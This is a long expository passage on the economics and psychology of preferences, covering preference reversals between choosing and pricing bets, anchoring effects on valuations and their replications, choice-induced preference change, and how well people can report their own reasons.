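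Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They added a sure sum of money, X, and looked at cases in which X fell between a person's two prices. For Ana, X could be $9, and she would then choose between the safer bet and $9, and between the long shot and $9. If her prices are right, she should take the $9 over the safer bet, which she priced at $7, and the long shot over the $9. Any other answer means that at least one price was wrong. The table gives the share of standard reversals that fell into each pattern.

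| Safer bet or $9? | Long shot or $9? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | Long shot | Preferences are circular | 10.0% |
| $9 | $9 | Price of the long shot is too high | 65.5% |
| Safer bet | Long shot | Price of the safer bet is too low | 6.1% |
| Safer bet | $9 | Both prices are wrong | 18.4% |

About 90 percent of the reversals were failures of procedure invariance. In 84 percent of the reversals, people asked for more than a sum of money, X, to give up the long shot, but then chose X over it. Even some of the circular patterns could have come from a mistake in one of the three choices.

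This experiment also answered a technical objection that several economists had raised in the 1980s. BDM guarantees honest prices only if people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory requires. People with consistent but unusual attitudes to risk might have a reason to misstate their prices, and so appear to reverse a preference. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided the problem by using prices only to rank the bets. Participants knew that the experimenters might draw two bets and let them play whichever they had priced higher. The reversals persisted even though the exact amounts no longer mattered.

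"The Causes of Preference Reversal" also found reversals when no risk was involved. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, about three quarters of people chose the earlier payment, but about three quarters put a higher price on the later one.

### Why prices favour the long shot

Tversky and his colleagues explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize influences a price more than it influences a choice. Similarly, when people price a delayed payment, the number of dollars counts for more than the number of years they must wait.

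The contingent weighting model, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988, makes this precise. A person ranks bets by a score that adds up the logarithms of the probability P and the prize X, with a weight on the prize that depends on the task:

- in choice, the score is log P + a log X;
- in pricing, it is log P + b log X, where b is larger than a.

With a weight of 1, this is the same as ranking the bets by their average winnings. The table shows the scores for Ana's two bets, calculated with base-10 logarithms.

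| Task | Weight on prize | Safer bet (28/36 chance of $10) | Long shot (3/36 chance of $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | a = 0.9 | −0.109 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.791 | −1.079 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.721 |
| Pricing | b = 1.1 | −0.109 + 1.1 × 1 = 0.991 | −1.079 + 1.1 × 2 = 1.121 |

Ana chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. The two bets score equally when the weight is about 0.97, so her preference reverses if a is below 0.97 and b is above it. A small difference in weights is enough because the bets are closely matched. If the long shot's prize were $60, the weight that makes the scores equal would rise to about 1.25, and she would both choose the safer bet and price it higher. If the prize were $200, that weight would fall to about 0.75, and she would favour the long shot in both tasks. Because b is always larger than a, the model can produce the standard reversal but never the opposite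 one, which must come from mistakes or changes of mind.

If people put a higher price on the long shot because prizes are in dollars, other kinds of prize should weaken the effect. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two. People still stated a price in dollars, but the prize was no longer a number they could start from. Reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent. So compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

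An earlier result also fits the model only partly. Across the 49 pairs in their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that a larger prize on the long shot made people more likely to price it above the safer bet, but had no effect on how often they chose it. Choices depended heavily on the possible losses. Students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot risked the larger loss, and 34 percent of the time when it did not. Yet the losses had no effect on the bets' relative prices, even though they were also in dollars. Being in the same unit as the price is therefore not enough to give a feature more weight. People pricing an attractive bet also need a starting point, and they apparently use the amount they could win.

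Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found data that the contingent weighting model could not fit, and proposed that people value odds and prizes the same way in each task but combine them differently. In some of their conditions, people seemed to add the two when rating how attractive a bet was, and to multiply them when setting a price. Suppose a safer bet scores 8 for its odds and 2 for its prize, and a long shot scores 4 and 5. Adding favours the safer bet by 10 to 9, while multiplying favours the long shot by 20 to 16.

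### Reversals without gambles

People also give contradictory answers when no bets are involved. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic told people that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and described two safety programmes. One would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Asked to choose, 67 percent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures without the $55 million and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. Only 4 percent gave an amount above $55 million, so nearly everyone else implied that they would prefer the cheaper programme if the other cost $55 million.

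The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. People who fill in a missing cost have to think about that exchange rate, while people who choose between the programmes can simply decide that lives matter more than money. This is called the prominence effect, meaning that the most important feature counts for more in a choice than in a task that requires a trade-off. Slovic had found something similar in 1975. He had people adjust two options until they were equally good, then later choose between the two. If the options were equal, people should have split about evenly, but most took the one that was better on the more important feature.

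Prominence and compatibility can work together, as when people give the most weight to probability in choosing between bets and to the prize in pricing them. Compatibility may also explain part of the result in the traffic example, because people answered in dollars and gave the cost more weight. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Robin Cubitt and colleagues that tested several explanations and found that none could account for the pattern alone.

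Even when everyone names a price, which option they price higher can depend on whether they see the options separately or together. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

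Hsee attributed the reversal to features that are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries lets people judge the number of entries. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had given a similar reason for his reversal, saying that the long shot's worth to him changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

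When people evaluate options separately, they can even offer more money for the option that contains less. Hsee described a dinner set with 24 intact pieces, and a larger set that contained the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, though a buyer could throw the broken pieces away. Those who saw both offered slightly more for the larger set. Experience does not fully prevent this, since John List found the same pattern among professional sports card dealers.

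### Could the reversals be random mistakes?

Anyone may occasionally tick the wrong box or misjudge a price. If mistakes explain reversals, people might have stable preferences after all. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this and proposed a simple test. Suppose that a share q of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that people make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let A be the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both tasks, B the share of standard reversals, C the share of opposite reversals, and D the share that favour the long shot in both tasks. If mistakes in the two tasks are independent, then

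q(1 − q) = (AD − BC) / ((A + D) − (B + C)).

| | Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary stakes | Grether and Plott, real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet in both tasks (A) | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Standard reversal (B) | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| Opposite reversal (C) | 3.1% | 8.4% |
| Long shot in both tasks (D) | 45.9% | 55.3% |
| q(1 − q) | 0.295 | 0.107 |

The product q(1 − q) is at most 0.25, when q is one half, so Lichtenstein and Slovic's figure of 0.295 is impossible if people have stable preferences and merely make mistakes. Grether and Plott's figure fits this explanation if about 12 percent of people truly prefer the safer bet and people make mistakes in about 32 percent of choices and 8 percent of prices. Out of 100 people, 88 would then prefer the long shot. About 28 of those would choose the safer bet by mistake, and nearly all of the 28 would still price the long shot higher. Mistakes can therefore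 produce far more standard reversals than opposite ones.

*Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010) re-examined the existing experiments and found that paying people in a way that rewards honesty generally does little to reduce the number of reversals. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reports pooled data in which the reversal rate was 41 percent without such payments and 36 percent with them. However, the payments brought choices and prices closer together overall. Without them, 52 percent of choices but only 32 percent of prices favoured the safer bet, compared with 41 and 28 percent with them. Stable preferences with random mistakes could explain the results with payments.

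In new experiments, Berg and colleagues found that playing the bets narrowed the gap between choices and prices even when nobody was paid. The gap was 28 percentage points when nobody played the bets and 11 when people saw the outcomes. The researchers suggest that people use the outcomes to keep score. The reversal rate hardly changed, from 41 to 39 percent. It fell to 16 percent only in an earlier experiment, where the researchers combined real payments with a prize scheme that gave people a strong reason to prefer the safer bet.

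Berg and colleagues are right that a large imbalance between the two kinds of reversal does not rule out mistakes. But the model's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The model has three unknowns, and the four shares contain only three independent numbers because they must add up to 100 percent. If the equations have a sensible solution, the model fits perfectly whether or not its explanation is correct.

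The explanation also requires people to price bets accurately but choose carelessly, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment that added a sure sum. If people truly valued the long shot at more than X and made mistakes in a third of their choices, they would have chosen X over it about a third of the time, but they did so in 84 percent of the reversals. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but the gap is large. Mistakes probably account for many reversals, and overpricing for much of the imbalance between the two kinds.

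### Does trading experience remove them?

A market might teach people to price bets more carefully. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people sell bets in a repeated second-price auction, in which the person who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. Reversals appeared in the first round as usual. After five rounds, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and standard reversals were no longer more common than opposite ones. People who repeated the BDM task alone did not improve in the same way.

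Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, suspected that the auction had produced this result. The market price was the second-lowest of five sellers' prices, so it was usually below the middle one. If people are unsure what a bet is worth and move their prices towards the last market price, their prices will tend to fall. Prices for the long shot can fall further, because its large prize makes a wider range of prices seem reasonable. Standard reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had discovered what they really wanted. Cox and Grether's data showed that people's prices did follow earlier market prices.

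To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues used auctions in which the middle price became the market price. They had 175 students trade two lotteries, a 19 percent chance of £18 and an 81 percent chance of £4, and then choose between them. The table compares that choice with the prices from the first and last of six rounds.

| | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
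| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The imbalance shrank somewhat for selling prices, but the total number of reversals did not fall. The same experience did reduce another inconsistency, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it. Loomes and colleagues point out that a market corrects only mistakes that cost money. Someone who asks too much for a long shot learns from missing a good sale, but not when the market price is too low for her to want to sell anyway.

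More direct lessons do reduce reversals. Loomes and colleagues describe experiments in which people lost money through a cycle of trades each time they reversed a preference. The participants soon stopped doing so and became more consistent about new bets as well. In one study, the lesson carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their prices for the long shot. Outside a laboratory, though, traders rarely exploit people's inconsistencies within minutes.

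### What decision times add

People usually take longer to choose between options they like almost equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this fact to separate mistakes from overpricing. In their model, prices contain random errors and are also too high on average for the long shot. The errors are most likely to change the order of two bets that a person values about equally, so choices that end in a reversal should tend to be slow.

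In their first experiment, 141 students priced 40 bets, chose between them in pairs, and priced them again. Choices of the safer bet took longer when the same person priced the long shot higher. When people chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher, their choices were slower in only one of the two payment schemes. These results are somewhat at odds with Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted. But people may not be good at reporting how close a decision was, and the rating scale in that study had only four levels.

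In the second experiment, some of the 215 participants ranked six bets at a time from most to least preferred, while others priced them as before. Standard reversals became much rarer in the ranking groups, and opposite reversals were now more common than standard ones, relative to how often people chose each bet. Choices that ended in a reversal were still slow. This is good evidence that uncertainty about close decisions produces some reversals under any method, while asking for prices makes the standard kind more common. A researcher who only needs to know which option people prefer would do better to ask for a ranking than for a price.

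Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found a difference in decision times that their model did not predict. All the groups faced the same choices, but the median decision took 13.4 seconds among people who had priced the bets and 9.6 seconds among those who had ranked them without any mention of prices. Thinking about prices first seems to have given people a second way of judging the bets, which competed with the one they would otherwise have used to choose.

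## Does the first answer create the preference that later answers express?

Pricing bets can slow people's later choices between them, but an early answer could have a much larger effect. If someone has no settled value for an object, the first price she accepts may become the value she sticks to. Her later answers would then be consistent with each other without expressing anything she wanted beforehand.

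### Social security numbers and keyboards

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this idea with an anchor, a number seen beforehand that pulls a later valuation towards it. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, so that 25 became $25, and said whether she would buy each product for that amount. She then stated the most she would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure gave her a reason to state her true maximum.

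Students with higher social security numbers offered more for all six products, including a box of chocolates, even though the number has nothing to do with how much a student would enjoy them.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
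| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students still agreed about which products were better. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the general level of people's valuations is arbitrary but the differences in value between products make sense.

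They suggest that people come to such questions with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose Ana would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She would certainly buy the average bottle for $3 and certainly refuse it at $40. Her range does not settle whether she would buy it for $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. If she remembers this when she names her own prices, the average bottle must now be worth at least $25 to her, and the rare one more.

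Ariely and colleagues do not try to explain how people make the first choice, but their account produces anchoring if people are about as likely to accept a high price as a low one within their range. Suppose Ana's range is $5 to $30, she has an even chance of accepting any price in it, and she later names the middle of the range her answer leaves. If the first price is $10, a yes leaves $10 to $30 and a no leaves $5 to $10, so she names $20 or $7.50, an average of $13.75. If the first price is $25, she names $27.50 or $15, an average of $21.25. Raising the first price by $15 therefore raises her average valuation by $7.50.

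### Pricing an unpleasant noise

The students might have treated their number as a hint about the retail price, or not known how much they would enjoy the products. Ariely and colleagues therefore used a sound that had no market price and that people could sample first. They played 132 people, mostly students, a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. Everyone then made nine decisions, each time naming the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. BDM determined the payments, which were real.

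People asked for an average of 60 cents to listen to a sound if they had first considered 50 cents, 40 cents if they had first considered 10 cents, and 44 cents if they had seen no figure. All three groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and their prices rose by similar proportions. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening.

The next experiment used sounds ten times as long, with social security numbers as anchors. It also varied the order of the sounds, which mattered a great deal.

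| | Price when it came first | Price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100-second sound | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600-second sound | $5.16 | $7.15 |

In the first round, people who started with the long sound asked for only $1.38 more to listen than people who started with one a sixth as long. By the last round the difference was $5.14, because the group that started with the short sound had raised their prices as the sounds got longer, and the other group had done the reverse.

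This helps to explain why people offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. Ariely and colleagues note that answers respond much more to quantity when the same person values both amounts. In one study of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna, the gap between the prices people gave for a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when each person priced both. A survey can therefore pass a scope test more easily by asking everyone about both quantities, but passing may show only that people remember their first answer.

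Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different unpleasant sounds after considering 10 cents for the first, 50 for the second and 90 for the third, or the same sums in reverse. For the third sound, students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first anchor outweighed the latest, even though it had come with a different sound. If people treated anchors as information, each anchor should have carried equal weight whatever its place in the sequence.

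The yes-or-no answers in this experiment also fit the idea of a range. At first, 55 percent of students were willing to listen for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. By the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 percent, as we would expect if the students had settled on a price by then.

Markets did not remove the anchor's effect. In groups of six to eight, students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to a sound. The three lowest bidders heard it, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Everyone in a group had considered the same anchor, either 10 cents or $1. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. Bids within a group grew more alike over time, but the two sets of groups did not converge.

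Anchors can also shift a trade-off that doesn't involve money, so their effect may not come only from people's difficulty in putting what they like into dollars. In a final experiment, people traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would put up with 162. But the effect does not seem to spread to comparisons with other experiences. When students ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, its place did not depend on their anchor. Anchors also did not significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise.

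### Orderly demand without stable preferences

Economists often study what people want by watching how they respond when a price changes. But if people buy less wine when its price rises, that does not prove they are comparing the new price with what wine is worth to them. People in the noise groups asked for sensible amounts more to hear longer sounds, even though the whole scale of their answers depended on a number the experimenter had picked. A researcher who had seen only one of the groups would have missed this and concluded that people were acting on what the sounds were worth to them.

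The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who choose at random will buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose Ana has $10 and splits it randomly between coffee and tea, spending an average of $5 on coffee. She will buy five cups on average at $1 each, but only two and a half at $2. Her demand falls because her money buys less, even if she has no preference between the drinks.

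Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers all her past choices and avoids contradicting them will satisfy the axioms of revealed preference, including transitivity, even if her first choice was arbitrary. To find out whether her preferences are stable, a researcher has to vary her starting point as well as the prices she faces later. Ariely and colleagues also expect people to respond more to changes they notice than to the general level of a price. They quote the economist John Rae, who argued in 1834 that a sudden tax on a wine might almost end its consumption, while people would adapt to a tax that rose slowly.

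This matters more when people's ranges are wider. If Ana would pay between $20 and $22 for a bottle, the arbitrary part of her valuation is at most $2, which economists can ignore for most purposes.

### Do the anchoring results replicate?

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports a similar experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, but with random numbers from a computer as the anchors. Among 78 buyers, the anchors had no detectable effect on offers for any of six products. Two groups of sellers showed small effects at most, and 108 people who priced simple lotteries showed none.

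By contrast, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports the effect in three experiments with real purchases. Most of these studies included a wireless keyboard, so they are easy to compare.

| Experiment | Buyers | Source of the number | Keyboard, lowest fifth | Keyboard, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Social security number | $16 | $56 |
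| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Computer | $31 | $28 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first | 116 | Social security number or card | $37 | $48 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second | 82 | Card | $27 | $55 |

Yoon and colleagues investigated why the earlier results differed. They compared classroom sessions with laboratory sessions, social security numbers with numbered cards drawn from a deck, and different explanations of what the study was for. None of these made a significant difference. Anchoring also occurred when people received a new number for each product, and when they first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across the three experiments, a number that was $1 higher raised the average offer by 19 to 26 cents.

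The range of the anchors was one difference that did seem to matter. Anchors had more effect when they covered the prices people might plausibly pay. If Ana would never spend more than $10 on chocolates, $40 and $80 are both absurd, and one is unlikely to affect her offer more than the other. The buyers in Los Angeles offered less than $5 on average for the chocolates and for a class organizer, so most numbers between 0 and 99 were far too high. Yoon and colleagues think this explains only part of the gap between the studies.

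Other replications are harder to interpret. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List published a replication of the noise experiment. Their effect was about half the original size and not statistically significant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, had objected before publication that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. The results were compatible with no effect, but also with a larger percentage difference than in the original.

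The strongest evidence against anchoring comes from *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), in which 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price between €0 and €9.90. The students said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the least they would accept. Those who rolled high prices asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low prices asked for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each extra €1 in the random price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, and the data rule out an effect much above 14 cents. Implausible anchors cannot explain this result, because the students valued the wine near the middle of the range.

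Ioannidis and colleagues think people respond to anchors when they mistake them for information. They pooled earlier experiments that used real payoffs and found a sizable effect when the anchor was informative or might have seemed so, but none when it was obviously random. They put social security numbers in the first category because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment had said the number was informative. On this view, the students in the original experiment trusted the number too much but did not necessarily lack preferences.

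This explanation is plausible for wine and keyboards, since a price can indicate quality. But only two papers supplied the results for obviously random anchors, and one of them was their own. Yoon and colleagues found anchoring with numbers from a deck of cards, though Ioannidis and colleagues object that the instructions did not rule out a link between the card and the true price. It is also hard to see what people could have learned from an anchor after hearing the noise themselves, or why the first of three anchors would be the most informative.

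Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies from 24 articles, but not the Amsterdam study. The average correlation between anchor and valuation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The anchor therefore explained about 7 percent of the variation in people's valuations, compared with 10 to 27 percent for the six products in the original experiment. The correlation was 0.42 when the anchor had some connection to the product and 0.21 when it was explicitly random. After Li and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, real payments made no clear difference. They found no significant sign of publication bias, but small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, so the true average may be lower.

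Anchoring therefore has an effect on average, but the effect is too weak and variable to support the idea that people have no values for ordinary goods. Most people seem to have a rough value in mind that a number can raise or lower, and a clearly random number shifts it only a little.

Surveys about public goods are more vulnerable because respondents often know little about the good and may think that a proposed tax reflects what the programme costs or is worth. Yoon and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Daniel McFadden and two colleagues asked people whether they would pay a certain sum to save 50,000 seabirds off the Pacific coast, and then asked for the most they would pay. People who were first asked about a higher sum then offered significantly more. Respondents' votes on the second price in the Exxon Valdez survey may also have depended partly on the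 first price they heard.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Anchors change the price people put on a thing, and psychologists have believed since the 1950s that choosing a thing also makes people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate several products, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who picks one painting over another must live with the flaws of the first and give up the attractions of the second, and she will feel better if she decides that the first was much nicer.

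Dozens of experiments repeated Brehm's result. But in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that the design of these experiments would show a shift even if nobody's preferences had changed, because a choice also reveals what a person already liked.

In one experiment, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys chose among stickers or sweets that they seemed to like equally. Each child chose between two options, then between the rejected option and a third. If the first choice had no effect, half the children were expected to pick the rejected option in the second round. Only 37 percent did, so the researchers concluded that rejecting an option had made children like it less.

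But suppose that each child had a slight preference all along. There are six ways to rank three fruits, and a child who picks the apple over the banana probably has one of these three:

- apple, banana, cherry;
- apple, cherry, banana;
- cherry, apple, banana.

The banana beats the cherry in only one of the three remaining rankings. If all six rankings were equally common at first, about a third of the children should pick the banana even if none of them changed their minds, and close to a third did.

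The same problem affects ratings. Say Ana's true liking is 8 out of 10 for one print and 6 for another, but her ratings are sometimes off by a point, and she first gives both a 7. She then chooses the print she truly prefers. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 8 and 6, so her liking for the chosen print seems to have risen and her liking for the other to have fallen, although neither has changed.

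Chen and Risen offered a proof that this will always happen if ratings are right on average but imperfect, and choices are at least partly guided by preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong. Suppose Ana first rates the prints 9 and 5, which exaggerates the true difference. She picks the better one and later rates them 8 and 6 on average, so the gap shrinks. Chen and Risen had assumed the gap would stay the same on average.

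Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that a false shift appears when two options start with equal ratings. They conclude that the old design is flawed but that decades of positive results are still informative, since the flaw does not always bias results in the same direction. That conclusion seems too generous. Dissonance should be strongest for close decisions, so most of the experiments used options that people had rated almost equally, and the design is most likely to exaggerate the effect in these cases.

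Chen and Risen measured the false shift directly. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some students chose between the two rankings, and others chose after the second. In the group that chose last, the print they later chose had already risen relative to the one they later rejected, so the choice could not have caused the shift. Only a larger shift among the students who chose before the second ranking would be evidence that choosing changes liking.

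Other researchers have tried to use choices that reveal nothing about existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues determined people's choices in advance but led them to believe the choices were their own, and people still came to prefer what they thought they had chosen. In 2012, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a method that didn't require deception. Suppose Ana likes Greece and Thailand equally as holiday destinations. The researchers would ask her to choose between Greece and a place she dislikes, and between Thailand and a place she loves. She would choose Greece and reject Thailand, but these choices don't show which of the two she prefers. Her rating of Greece should therefore rise relative to Thailand only if choosing itself has an effect, and the researchers found that such ratings did move apart.

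Johansson and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect with photographs of faces, using a trick that made people believe they had chosen a face they had rejected. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and concluded that choice changes preferences rather than merely reflecting them. However, *Does choice change preferences* describes a large preregistered experiment with real payoffs, in which people's first choices between gambles were effectively random. Having chosen a gamble before did not make people more likely to choose it later. Choosing probably affects how much people like pictures and holidays, but there is less reason to think that it changes what they do when money is at stake.

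### Assembling an answer from memory

If people do not recall a value, they have to work one out from whatever comes to mind. Yoon and colleagues describe evidence of this from Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, who asked people whether the average German car cost more or less than a given sum. People were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after a high figure, and "Golf" and "VW" after a low one. Considering a price seems to bring to mind facts that fit it, which people then use in their own estimate.

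In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed this idea into a general account called query theory. They propose that people value an object by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want to keep this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" Recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, so the first has more influence on the final value. The situation determines which question comes first.

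Johnson and colleagues used the theory to explain why people who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much to part with it as others would give up to get it. The usual explanation is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. They suggested instead that owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, while people choosing between a mug and cash think first of reasons to take the cash. When asked to list their thoughts, the two groups gave different reasons in a different order, and these reasons predicted how much they valued the mug.

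They then told people which reasons to list first. When owners began with the advantages of the money and choosers began with the advantages of the mug, the gap between their valuations disappeared. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap among people who did not own a mug. This is better evidence than the lists alone, because people might have settled on a price first and then thought of reasons to justify it. But telling owners to start with reasons for selling may also suggest to them that selling is sensible, which could explain some of the change.

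On this account, an answer can depend on the question even when every reason behind it is genuine. An owner who thinks first of her morning coffee and a chooser who thinks first of what else the money would buy may agree with each other's reasons once they hear them. An interviewer can test how much the order of reasons matters by asking some people first for reasons in favour and others first for reasons against. If the two groups give similar values, the order probably had little effect.

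## Can people say what they like and why?

The mug owners and choosers gave different reasons, and those reasons helped determine how much they valued the mug. But people may give reasons that played no part in what they chose, which is a problem for anyone who elicits preferences by interview. A company that asks a customer why she likes a product usually wants to predict what else she will like. If she is guessing at her reasons, the prediction may fail even though she is honest.

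### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

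Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. For example, quality is a more plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings than its position on the table. On this view, people often explain their choices correctly, but only when the real cause is also obvious.

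In a more direct test of this idea, they had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read it as part of the scene could therefore have answered without consulting their own reactions.

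These experiments do not show how often people misjudge what influenced them, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected this to happen. Most of their own predictions about what would influence people were also wrong. They accepted that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Position may not have been any shopper's reason for choosing a pair of stockings. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an argument that the psychologists Smith and Miller made in 1978. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before, and switches if the new pair is at least as good, will end up with the last pair, and she can truthfully say that she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees flats on Monday, Tuesday,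 Wednesday and Thursday and takes the last one. The order of the viewings affected the choice, but the reason for it was not that the viewing was on Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related philosophical point that someone may be able to observe her own decision process but not what caused it.

This is a better reason to think the shopper is honest than to think her answer is useful. If she says that the last pair was better made, she is wrong, and a manufacturer who believed her would look for a difference that does not exist. But the stockings were identical, so there was no good reason for people to find. A fairer test would use options that differ.

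### How well people know what matters to them

Researchers can compare the weight people say they give each feature with the weights that best predict their choices. If Ana says rent matters most to her in a flat, but keeps choosing bright flats whatever the rent, her stated weights are wrong.

Early studies of this kind suggested that people know little about their own priorities. When Slovic and two colleagues studied 13 professional stockbrokers in 1972, the correlation between stated weights and weights inferred from the brokers' judgements was only 0.34. Newell and Shanks think the studies' methods explain part of the mismatch. A doctor might treat being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs, looking at one in some cases and the other in the rest. She would truthfully call both very important, but a statistical model of her decisions would give each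 a moderate weight. Researchers also tended to ask for the weights only once, after a long series of judgements.

People do better when they only have to recognise their priorities. In 2000, Harries and colleagues showed family doctors 12 bar charts, one of which displayed the weights behind the doctor's own prescribing decisions ten months earlier. Each doctor picked the three charts that seemed closest. About half included their own, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Careful interviews can help too. Ikomi and Guion interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgements. For 12 of them, the priorities they described predicted their judgements better than weights inferred from their past judgements.

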